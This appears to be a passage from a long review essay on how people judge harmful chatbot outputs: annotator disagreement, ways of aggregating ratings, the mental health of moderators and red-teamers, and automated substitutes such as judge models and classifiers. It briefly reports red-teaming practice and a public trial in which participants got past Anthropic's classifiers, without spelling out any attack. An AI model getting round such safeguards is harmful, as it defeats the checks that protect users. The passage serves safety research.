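Safety datasets usually have three to five annotators per conversation, too few to show much about how people disagree. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States, from a range of ages and ethnic groups, to judge the same 350 conversations in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers discarded the judgments of 19 annotators who seemed careless, which left 104 per conversation. A second set has 990 conversations with 60–70 judgments each, from annotators in the United States and India.

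The annotators answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, on topics such as dangerous content, bias and misinformation. If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, the researchers counted that annotator as judging the conversation unsafe. Even so, just over 60% of the judgments were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

Google's safety experts judged the conversations too, and disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and did the reverse for 4%. The experts may have noticed dangers that the annotators missed. They also write the company's safety guidelines, so they may have been applying rules that the public doesn't share.

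DICES is strong evidence that people disagree about whether an output is unsafe, but much weaker evidence about severity, because only the experts graded how harmful each conversation was. Aroyo and colleagues also deliberately included many unsafe conversations, so the rate of disagreement would probably differ in ordinary use.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers more of the world but less harmful material. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, rated the responses from "terrible" to "perfect" and filled in a detailed survey about themselves. They wrote their own prompts, often on controversial subjects. When several people asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists, they still preferred different responses. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's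 favourite when it appeared beside three others. These results show that people want different things from a model, but Kirk and colleagues classed only 0.06% of the dataset as toxic, so we can't tell from PRISM whether people agree about the worst outputs.

### Background and experience

People's backgrounds explain some of the disagreement about harm, but people who share a background still disagree a great deal. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender from a model without safety training. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Age, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to the toxicity ratings.

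Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups they tested. A developer who recruited one woman and one man would therefore learn little about what either group thinks.

Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful other people would find them. Participants consistently rated the harm to others higher, by an amount that varied between demographic groups. One participant, for example, wrote that an image of a man covered in red paint could look violent to some people, but that the description said it was paint. Annotators who are told only to "rate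 the harm" have to decide whose reaction they are reporting.

An annotator's experience may not affect a judgment unless something brings it to mind. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested this on 104 people who rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). Before seeing any posts, 60 discussed their experience of the subject with a chatbot, and a model turned the conversation into a short first-person account that they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

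People who had the conversation gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 among those who had not. They also agreed less with one another (α was 0.07, compared with 0.11). People recruited for direct experience of a subject, such as immigrants for the posts about immigration, did not give significantly different harm ratings from everyone else. The experiment was small, and agreement was very low because Munir and colleagues had written the posts to divide opinion. The conversation may also have hinted that the researchers hoped to find harm. Still, the results suggest that a hurried labelling task can make people's judgments look more alike than they are.

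### What an average hides

An average can make a grave harm to a few people look mild. Suppose 100 people rate the severity of two outputs from 0 to 100. One output mocks a rare disability. The five people who have the disability rate it 100, and the other 95 rate it 5. The second output is a crude joke that everyone rates 15. The average is 9.75 for the mockery and 15 for the joke, so a reward model trained on averages would learn that the joke is worse.

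Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. They would record that 95 people find the joke worse and five find the mockery worse, but not that those five find the mockery devastating.

Opposite changes in ratings can also cancel out in the average. In Munir and colleagues' experiment, the average harm rating for posts about gender was almost the same in the group that had no conversation (2.94) and the group that had one (2.88). But the ratings were much more spread out after the conversation, because some people judged the posts more harshly and others more leniently.

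Kirk and colleagues found that a model can suit a population well on average but serve a minority worse. They simulated groups of 100 US participants choosing one model for everybody. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups appeared to choose models that suited the population better on average, but left non-white participants worse off. The simulation concerned general preferences, not harm, but averaging judgments of harm could hide worse results for a minority in the same way.

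### Whose judgments should count?

When annotators disagree, the simplest policy is to use the majority's label. This takes little work, and a few careless or malicious annotators can't change the result. But it discards minority views and any information about how strongly people feel. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings combined in different ways, then had another model score the toxicity of their outputs.

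| How the ratings were combined | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety. Their result for unanimous cases only weakly supports this. People disagreed about most responses, so requiring unanimity also left much less training data. Averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping every one, so most of the advantage over majority voting may come from recording degrees of toxicity instead of preserving each person's view.

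A developer could instead train a separate model for each group, or even each person, so that people with different values don't have to accept one compromise. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data to adapt models to individual users. But agreement within groups is low, so a model of "what women think" would misrepresent many women. Personal models also handle harm to third parties poorly, because a model adapted to a user who sees nothing wrong with a robbery plan might provide one.

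*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) instead makes the range of a model's outputs match the range of values that people hold. This works well for questions with several reasonable answers, but badly for dangerous requests. If 5% of people approved of providing a robbery plan, the model would provide one 5% of the time, which would not be a fair compromise.

Giving more weight to severe harms, or to the people they affect, would directly address the disability example. People who belong to a mocked group may also understand an insult that others miss. But it is hard to decide how much weight to give and to whom. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents proposed a fine of 10¹⁷ units of currency, and without a cap that answer would have outweighed everyone else's. Rescaling everybody's answers to the same range prevents this, but also removes any real difference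 in how badly people would be hurt. For many dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a bomb, there is no obvious affected group to consult. Since direct experience made no significant difference to the ratings in Munir and colleagues' study, recruiting people by category might not be enough to bring that experience into the data.

A written policy can override the annotators. BeaverTails, for example, has a rule that safe answers always rank above unsafe ones. A policy can protect a small group that would lose every vote, and can cover harms that most people don't recognise. Jiang and colleagues warn, for instance, that ordinary users may underestimate the dangers of selling prescription drugs online. But people still disagree about what is harmful, and those who write the policy have to decide whose view to adopt. Jiang and colleagues argue that using a single set of rules for the whole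 world wrongly assumes that people everywhere see harm in the same way.

Each of these options requires the developer to know that the disagreement exists. If 5% of people consider an output gravely harmful, three randomly chosen annotators have only a 14% chance of including one of them, while a group of 104 would include about five. Judgments on harmful outputs therefore require more annotators per output, and more kinds of people, than most datasets have. Disputed outputs need this most, because a few annotators are enough for an output that almost everyone condemns.

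Adding more annotators can't make a single score represent everyone. If one group thinks the mockery is worse and another thinks the joke is, any score that ranks the two outputs will contradict one group's judgment. A developer could keep a separate score for each group and reject an output if any group finds it gravely harmful. That would protect the five people in the disability example, but it would also let any group veto an accurate answer that it finds offensive.

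## What does the work do to the people who judge harmful outputs?

Asking more people to judge each harmful output also exposes more people to it. Most of the evidence on the effects comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Moderators often see pictures and videos of real violence, while annotators who judge a chatbot's answers mostly read text, so moderators' symptoms are only a rough guide to annotators'. Researchers have studied far fewer red-teamers.

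### Labelling, moderation and red-teaming

An annotator who compares the bank robbery plan with a refusal has to read the plan. A moderator who finds it on a social network has to read it and decide whether to remove it. A red-teamer has to think of the robbery first. Gillespie and colleagues write that a red-teamer may take on the persona of a harasser or a terrorist, invent a way for that person to misuse the model, and then judge the output. Some red-teamers study real hate groups beforehand to learn how the members behave.

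*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed for a living, and 25 of them did at least two of these jobs. Most worked with content for 30–40 hours a week, but the median for the nine red-teamers was 15 hours.

Contracts and pay vary widely. According to Gillespie and colleagues, some red-teamers are employees with secure jobs, although they may not be free to refuse an assignment. Others work for outside contractors, often overseas, or take single tasks on crowdwork platforms. Companies may offer outside experts job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of a group of moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of a small group of US moderators earned at least $90,000.

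Social media moderation and AI training sometimes use the same workforce. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Content Exposure* how Kenyan moderators at the outsourcing company Sama labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to help make ChatGPT safer. The researchers also interviewed 15 current and former moderators in Africa who had worked on content for Meta or TikTok. Some had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the job was only when training began. Many had moved to another country for the job, and their work permits expired while the employer's applications for longer ones dragged on. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from talking about the work, even to their families.

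### Symptoms among content moderators

Gauthier and colleagues ran two studies. In one, 166 moderators in the four countries above filled in standard mental health questionnaires. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content, and about two-thirds had dealt with material on the physical or sexual abuse of children. In the other, 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers answered the same questionnaires and spoke to trained clinical interviewers. The comparison group did not expect to see anything distressing at work.

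The table gives the share of each group that scored above the questionnaires' clinical cut-offs. PTSD is post-traumatic stress disorder, and the physical symptoms include headaches and stomach problems.

| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
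| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

These rates of PTSD and depression are far above those Gauthier and colleagues cite for the general population, which are at most 8.4% and 10.4% over a year. The two US groups were so small that the differences between them on PTSD and depression could be due to chance. However, the moderators had significantly more physical symptoms, while the comparison group drank more.

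Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers found that only one met the criteria for a diagnosis. If the questionnaire overestimates PTSD as much among the international moderators, their true rate would be well below 26%. The paper also gives a rate of 47.8% for that group, but this counts only the 90 people who reported a traumatic event.

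The interviewers rated the US moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's (d = 1.50), a very large gap by the usual standards of psychology. But on a scale from 0 to 80, the moderators averaged only 5.6 and the comparison group 0.04. Part of the gap may come from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people whose experiences met the official definition of trauma. That definition can include repeated exposure to disturbing material at work. All 19 moderators met it in the interviews, but only one person in the comparison group did, so the other 25 apparently counted as having no symptoms.

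The interviews also suggested more depression among the moderators. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 people in the other group, and 11 had a history of major depression, compared with 7 in the other group. Some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in depression or mood disorders, although the moderators' PTSD ratings were still higher.

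The African survey found more distress. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 moderators from 12 countries, 83 of whom had left the work. On a ten-question measure of general distress, 55% scored in the two most severe categories. The average score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 in an earlier survey of 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas. The two surveys recruited people differently, so some of the gap may reflect who chose to answer.

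Former moderators were worse off than current ones. Among those who had worked on TikTok, the average score was 21.1 for former moderators and 17.2 for current ones. In the interviews, former moderators described flashbacks, fear of strangers and a need to keep away from their own children. The effects may well last for years, but the difference could have other causes. The most distressed people may be the most likely to quit, and losing a job is itself distressing. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not.

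Neither research team measured the moderators' mental health before they started the work, so people who were already unwell could account for some of the results. All the participants had volunteered. Abdelkadir and colleagues advertised in moderators' online groups, which may attract people with grievances, while those too distressed to revisit the subject may have stayed away. Gauthier and colleagues collected some of their data during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many of the moderators worked alone at home. Much of the material was visual, so these studies don't show how often reading a chatbot's harmful answers makes people ill.

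The American manual of mental disorders counts repeated exposure to traumatic material at work as a possible cause of PTSD, and Gillespie and colleagues report that moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a medical assessment in Kenya had found severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators. Abdelkadir and colleagues write that over 150 moderators have founded an African union and that some are suing platforms and their contractors. One former moderator told them that companies would not hire somebody who had sued an employer.

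### Is the cause the material or the job?

Researchers disagree about how much of the distress comes from the material and how much from working conditions. In two surveys by Spence and colleagues, which Gauthier and colleagues summarise, moderators with more exposure to disturbing content were more distressed. In the first survey, 53% of 167 moderators had clinical levels of distress. Similarly, in the AURA survey, people who worked with content for longer stretches reported worse sleep. The African survey measured exposure on a seven-step scale from rarely to many times a day. After adjusting for platform, length of service and several other factors, each step up was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, or about 5.4 points between the two ends of the scale.

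Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between symptoms and how many hours a day moderators spent on distressing content. Symptoms were worse in moderators who had more stress in their lives, coped by avoiding their problems, or often had thoughts such as "I'm a loser". Moderators who thought their workplace cared little about wellbeing were more depressed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the workplace and people's ways of responding matter, not just the amount of exposure.

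Their data do not rule out a substantial effect of exposure. Most of the moderators spent four hours a day or less on distressing content, perhaps because employers had capped it, and an effect is hard to detect when everyone's exposure is similar. In the international group, each extra hour was associated with 0.64 more points on the PTSD questionnaire, where the clinical cut-off is 27.5. The margin of error ran from a decrease of 0.64 points to an increase of 1.91, a range that includes both no effect and a fairly large one.

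The analysis may also have hidden some of the effect of hours of exposure, because it held constant how much people's intrusive memories of the material upset them. If exposure makes people ill by giving them upsetting memories, this adjustment removes part of the harm the analysis was supposed to measure. Negative thoughts were the strongest predictor, but thinking that you are a failure is close to being a symptom of depression, so it isn't surprising that the two go together. Negative thoughts did predict symptoms three months later, but that analysis didn't adjust for how depressed people already were.

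Still, the African interviews suggest that the material is not the only cause of moderators' distress. One moderator with an expired permit described being afraid that the police would stop them on the way to the shops. Others described pay that barely covered the rent and software that recorded how busy they were. One kept refreshing an empty queue so that the software would not record them as less busy. These things would be stressful in any job. But interviews can't show how much each of them contributes, and people who are already depressed may judge their workplace more harshly.

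The two explanations are compatible. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that working conditions may matter most where exposure is already limited, and that exposure could matter more where people spend longer on the worst material.

To separate the effects of exposure from those of working conditions, researchers would have to vary the two independently. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) points out that few studies have followed moderators over time, so researchers have borrowed evidence from jobs such as emergency dispatch and journalism. A better study would measure people's mental health before they start, then randomly assign some to one hour a day of harmful content and others to three, with ordinary labelling for the rest of the day. Within each group, half would get better pay, looser quotas and independent counselling. The researchers would log what each person saw and follow everyone,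 including those who quit, for a year or two.

If the material is the main cause of the harm, people who view it for one hour a day should do better whatever their working conditions. If conditions are the main cause, the number of hours should make little difference. If poor conditions make people more vulnerable to the material, the extra hours should do the most damage in the group without improved conditions. Such a trial would be easiest to justify at a company where people already spend three hours a day or more on this content, because nobody would be made worse off.

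### Guilt at succeeding

Red-teamers ask the model for harmful outputs themselves, so they can't blame someone else for the request, as an annotator who reads a robbery plan can. In AURA, Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful outputs, the worse they could feel about themselves. One red-teamer had to read white supremacist blogs, absorb the way people talked there and bring that language back to the team. The researchers describe the result as moral injury, distress at having done or seen something that violates one's own moral beliefs.

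This finding comes from very few people. Only seven of the 22 people interviewed did any red-teaming, and the interviews took place in mid-2023, when the job was new. Zhang and colleagues later asked 14 content workers which of the problems the team had identified were real, and moral injury was among the three that got the least agreement. But only one of the 14 listed AI testing as their role, so the group was a poor check on what red-teamers feel.

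In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that helping to produce harmful material carries risks that viewing it does not. They draw on AURA, press accounts and research on other occupations, rather than interviews with red-teamers. Actors, for example, sometimes have nightmares about their characters' traumas or start to confuse a character's thoughts with their own.

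The most relevant cited experiment put people in virtual reality and told them to give electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The participants showed physical signs of stress, even when the learner communicated only by text, though less strongly than when they could see and hear her. Knowing that nobody is being hurt evidently doesn't remove all the discomfort, but one laboratory session can't show that the distress lasts.

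Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that when Anthropic asked its red-teamers about their wellbeing, they reported feeling positive about the task. Those red-teamers were crowdworkers, and Anthropic had consulted safety professionals about how to protect them. Someone who spends an afternoon trying to provoke a chatbot may have a very different experience from someone who studies child abuse or extremism for months.

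Pendse and colleagues propose borrowing methods actors use to leave a role behind. A red-teamer could use a separate username and chat program for the work, and talk to colleagues afterwards about how it felt to succeed. Managers could also vary people's assignments. These measures would cost little and seem unlikely to affect the data, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers.

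### What workers know before they start

Crowdworkers usually depend on the person who wrote the task to warn them about sensitive content. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who had designed tasks involving such content, 16 in industry and seven in universities. They found few shared standards. Some designers named the type of content and explained why it might be upsetting. Others thought an accurate description of the task was warning enough, or added keywords such as "toxicity" and left workers to draw their own conclusions.

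Designers often guessed how much workers could bear. One assumed that most crowdworkers had already seen the worst of the internet. Another was taken aback when a worker said a task had given him PTSD. A third had stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers would exaggerate their complaints. Even at companies with written rules on warnings, designers rarely mentioned any penalty for breaking those rules.

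They also disagreed about how warnings affect the data. Some feared that a warning would influence workers' answers or drive away the workers they needed. Others believed that prepared workers gave better answers, and one had noticed more short, vague responses after failing to warn people properly. These are only impressions, but a designer could test them by showing a warning to a random half of the workers and comparing the two groups' labels and dropout rates.

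### Protecting people without distorting the labels

Limits on daily exposure are the most direct protection if the material itself does the harm. They also seem unlikely to make the labels worse and may improve them, since one participant in AURA said that becoming hardened to harmful content can impair a person's judgment. But halving everyone's hours means hiring about twice as many people. Sharing out the work this way should reduce the harm if most of it comes from long hours, but it puts more people at risk if a single appalling item can do lasting damage.

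Opt-outs protect people who know their own limits, if they can afford to leave. One designer in Qian and colleagues' study told workers they could quit at any time without hurting their standing, but anyone who quit lost their pay.

Opt-outs can also bias the labels, because the people most hurt by an output may be the first to opt out. In the earlier example of an output that mocks a rare disability, the average severity rating falls from 9.75 to 5 if the five people who have the disability opt out. One designer chose not to filter out sensitive workers because the task needed their reactions. It would be fairer to pay people for items they skip, and to record each skip, since skipping an item suggests that it may be severe.

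Counselling doesn't change what annotators read, so it shouldn't bias their judgments directly. How much it helps depends on whether people trust it. All 67 people in the AURA survey had access to professional support, and 48 used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. Its average rating for usefulness was 3.9 out of 5. The moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed all found their employers' programmes unhelpful. They said counsellors passed on what they heard to managers, and one moderator calculated that two counsellors could see at most 42 of the more than 200 people on a shift. The moderators wanted independent therapists trained in trauma.

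Low use of counselling is therefore weak evidence that people are well. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about a public red-teaming event whose organisers called it safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists.

Blurring pictures or showing them in greyscale works reasonably well. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments in which these changes improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate. Moderators in Africa were less enthusiastic about a tool that greys out parts of an image. One explained that it can hide the detail that breaks the rules, and the moderator then loses marks for accuracy. Blurring is little use for text such as a robbery plan or a racist insult, because an annotator has to understand the words to judge them.

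A prepared list of prompts can ease red-teamers' guilt. One person in AURA found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." But somebody still has to write the list, and red-teamers who use it test only what its writers thought of. Prepared prompts are therefore better for checking a new model for known failures than for finding new ones.

### Does softened text help?

Park and colleagues tested whether software could do for text what blurring does for pictures. Their system, HateBuffer, hides the group that a comment attacks and replaces the offensive words with milder ones. For example, in a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", it covered the word "women" and replaced "downfall" with "embarrassing moment".

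In one study, 80 people acted as moderators for a fictional news site. Each read the same 100 Korean comments, half of them hateful, rated how hateful each one was and decided whether to delete it. They were split into four groups of 20. One group saw the original text. The other three saw comments with the target hidden, with the wording softened, or with both changes and the option to click to see the original. The study measured mood on a scale from −24 to +24, where higher is better.

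| | Original text | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, with option to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood before → after | 12.0 → 2.0 | 10.7 → 2.7 | 10.4 → 0.2 | 10.4 → −0.3 |
| Fatigue before → after | 2.6 → 9.1 | 2.3 → 6.2 | 2.8 → 8.4 | 3.8 → 10.5 |
| Severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
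| Minutes taken | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

HateBuffer's softened wording didn't protect people's mood. Everyone felt worse and more tired afterwards, with no significant difference between the groups. Yet 75% of the people who rated the softened wording agreed that it had protected their wellbeing. In interviews, some said that it kept them at a distance from the commenters' opinions, while people who had read the original text worried that they were starting to absorb those opinions. This may be a real benefit that a mood questionnaire wouldn't detect, or people may simply have liked the idea of the tool. The softened versions also took longer, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

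Most participants were young adults without moderation experience, and the task took less than half an hour on average, so the experiment can't show what HateBuffer would do for someone who reads hate speech every day. It does offer a rare measurement of how people feel after reading harmful text. In the group that saw the original comments, mood fell by ten points in about 18 minutes. But no group read only harmless comments, and rating 100 comments of any kind might make people tired and irritable.

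Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups either, which is encouraging but far from proof that the changes are harmless. People who couldn't see the target deleted eight percentage points fewer of the hateful comments, but results varied so much from person to person that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 27 points to a gain of about 11.

The severity ratings are a bigger concern for preference data. People rated hateful comments as significantly milder in all three modified versions, by roughly 0.3–0.4 points on the five-point scale. A moderator who only has to keep or delete a comment may still make the right choice. But if a developer attaches those ratings to the original text, the reward model will learn to rate that text as less severe than people would.

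The software could also distort comparisons. If it softens one of two insults more than the other, an annotator may correctly pick the worse of the softened versions but be wrong about which original is worse. A developer could check for this by having a few people judge the originals and comparing their rankings with those from the softened versions.

HateBuffer also depended on people reading the original comments first. The comments came from a dataset in which annotators had already marked the targets and offensive words, and the researchers chose the best of several rewordings by hand. With new material, a model would have to find and soften the offensive parts by itself, and annotators wouldn't see whatever it wrongly removed.

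## Can harmful outputs be judged without people reading them?

Even when software softens a hateful comment, a person still has to read the result. A more ambitious approach removes the human reader, usually by having a language model, called a judge model, assess the outputs instead.

### Judging by written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known early example. It started with a model trained to be helpful but not harmless. Given a request like the bank robbery one, the model wrote an answer, criticised it using one of 16 written principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, the model gave two answers to each prompt, and a judge model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced the human comparisons about harm, and the rest of the process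 was ordinary RLHF.

A judge model can attach a probability to each choice, which a single annotator doesn't do. But when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a difference of only 0.4 points between the two answers' scores, so these labels could hardly record that one answer was far worse than another.

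Constitutional AI removed human judgments of harm from the training labels, but people still had a large part in the process. They wrote about 42,000 of the red-team prompts, made all the helpfulness comparisons, and chose the principles. The evidence that the method worked also came from people reading the outputs. Crowdworkers compared the finished models' answers, in about 8,000 comparisons for harmlessness alone, and generally found the new models less harmful than the earlier ones.

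Developers have since used judge models for more tasks. Anthropic uses its 2026 constitution to generate and grade training data. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules, while a judge model with access to the rules grades its answers. In October 2025, OpenAI released judge models that apply any policy a developer supplies, so the developer can change the rules without collecting new labels.

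Academic researchers rely on judge models too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both to build its cleaned training data and to measure how often the trained models gave harmful responses. If the judge misses some kind of harm, that harm can stay in the training data and go uncounted in the results.

### Breaking harm into smaller questions

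A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't define harm. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues described in 2024, use narrower descriptions, such as that the answer apologises briefly, lectures the user or contains forbidden content. A judge model estimates the probability that each description fits, and the developer adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness.

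Suppose a brief apology is worth 1 point, a lecture −2 and forbidden content −10. A refusal that apologises but also lectures the user would score about −1, while the robbery plan would score about −10. The weights give the developer some direct control over how heavily each fault is penalised. But all forbidden content loses the same 10 points unless somebody writes separate questions for robbery, poisoning and insults.

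The method scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines refusing unsafe requests with answering safe ones, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety judgments. The researchers labelled about 500 answers by hand to tune the questions, while a typical safety dataset contains tens of thousands of comparisons.

Some of these smaller questions are no easier than the original one. Almost anyone can recognise an apology, but deciding whether an answer contains forbidden content may require knowing whether a list of chemicals is a recipe or a school exercise. Rules are more useful for controlling how a model refuses than for deciding what it should refuse.

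### Classifiers trained on invented examples

A developer can also train a classifier on harmful text written by a model, without asking people to label each example. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in 2025. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, mostly about chemical weapons. A language model used the list to write prompts and answers, then varied their language and style. Each text was generated from a particular entry in the list, and that entry determined its label.

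This addresses the problem of rare styles that Fluri and colleagues identified, at least for the styles that someone thinks to include. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 86% of 10,000 synthetic attacks, compared with 4.4% for the protected model. The protection increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the system by about 24%.

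Those attacks were synthetic too, so the test could easily have missed the same kinds of attack that the training data did. Anthropic also invited people to attack the system. In a public trial in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels within about a week. The classifiers had greatly reduced the number of harmful outputs anyone needed to read, but people were needed to find the remaining failures.

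### Asking about behaviour before it happens

Another approach is to ask people to judge hypothetical harmful behaviour before an agent carries it out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. It is meant for agents such as self-driving cars, which would otherwise have to crash before people could give feedback that crashing is bad.

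ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment behaves, such as how a car moves when it steers. It uses that model to generate imagined sequences of behaviour and asks a person to rate them. It then trains several reward models at once on the ratings and repeats the process. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training.

The system looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

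- behaviour with a high predicted reward, which can expose bad behaviour that the reward models overrate
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, which provides examples of disasters and can expose good behaviour that the reward models underrate
- behaviour on which the reward models disagree
- behaviour unlike anything the person has rated so far

An extra term in the search keeps the imagined behaviour realistic. Weakening this term lets the system explore more extreme cases, but some of them might never occur.

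Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task and a car racing game. When the agents started from unfamiliar positions, ReQueST performed at least twice as well as the methods they compared it with. A program replaced the human raters, so the experiments didn't test whether people can judge imagined behaviour reliably. Rahtz and colleagues partly tested this in 2022 by having human contractors rate imagined behaviour in a 3D apple-collecting game. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

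ReQueST supports the case for judging very bad outcomes, since it deliberately generates imagined ones for people to rate without causing real accidents. This advantage mostly disappears with text, because an imagined robbery plan is still a robbery plan, and an annotator who rates it reads the same words as one who rates a real output.

A developer could instead describe the output, as Jiang and colleagues did with one-line descriptions of social media posts. People can say that a workable plan for poisoning a relative is worse than a workable plan for robbing a bank without seeing either plan. Such judgments could provide the comparisons across prompts that preference datasets lack. Developers could also use descriptions to ask people about the gambles that Skalse and colleagues analysed. But somebody or something still has to decide which description fits each output, and deciding whether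 a plan is workable is often the hardest part of the judgment.

### Flagging unfamiliar requests

Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an input differs from a set of familiar ones. Bai and colleagues used it to detect harmful prompts, with either ten harmful examples or none.

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these lists for many helpful prompts and calculated the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a new prompt with activations x, they calculated the Mahalanobis distance (in its squared form):

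(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Unlike ordinary distance, this measure accounts for which combinations of activations are usual. Suppose there are only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt with activations of 1 and 1 has a distance of about 1, because the two numbers usually rise together. A prompt with 1 and −1 has a distance of 20, though neither number is unusual by itself. Bai and colleagues got better results by subtracting the distance each prompt would have if the activations were uncorrelated, which is 2 for both prompts, so that the remainder measures how unusual the combination is.

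Their results of about 85% with no harmful examples and 94% with ten are the chances that a harmful prompt gets a higher warning score than a helpful one. They are not the share of harmful requests that a filter would reject, which depends on how many ordinary requests the developer is willing to reject as well. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that rejects 5% of ordinary requests would catch about 43% of harmful ones with no harmful examples and 71% with ten.

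The method also doesn't show why a prompt is unusual. A request about medieval shipbuilding might get a high warning score if the helpful examples contain nothing like it. Someone still has to judge whether the flagged material is harmful, or accept that the system will reject some harmless requests.

### Choosing which outputs people read

If people have to read some harmful outputs, a developer can choose the ones whose labels are most useful for training. In 2025, Google researchers reported doing this with advertisements. A language model first labeled each ad as clickbait or acceptable. The researchers then grouped similar ads, looked for pairs that were nearly alike but had different labels, and sent those pairs to experts. They repeated this with each improved model.

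In a test on clickbait, fewer than 500 expert labels replaced about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. Agreement with the experts rose by 55–65% in the larger of two small models and stayed about the same in the smaller one. The new labels were more informative and also came from experts, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Clickbait is also much milder than most of the material that concerns safety teams. Still, cutting the number of labels by a factor of 200 without losing accuracy would spare annotators a lot of reading.

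If people review only the outputs about which a model is least certain, they will never see the harmful ones it confidently misjudges, such as a well-written robbery plan that it rates as helpful advice. REFORM and ReQueST partly avoid this by also searching among high-scoring outputs. A developer can add a random sample, but it will usually miss rare harms. If one output in 10,000 contains a particular harm, people would have to read about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

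### How often do judge models get it wrong?

Most of these substitutes depend on a judge model or classifier at some point. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare such judges with people, with results that range from excellent to poor.

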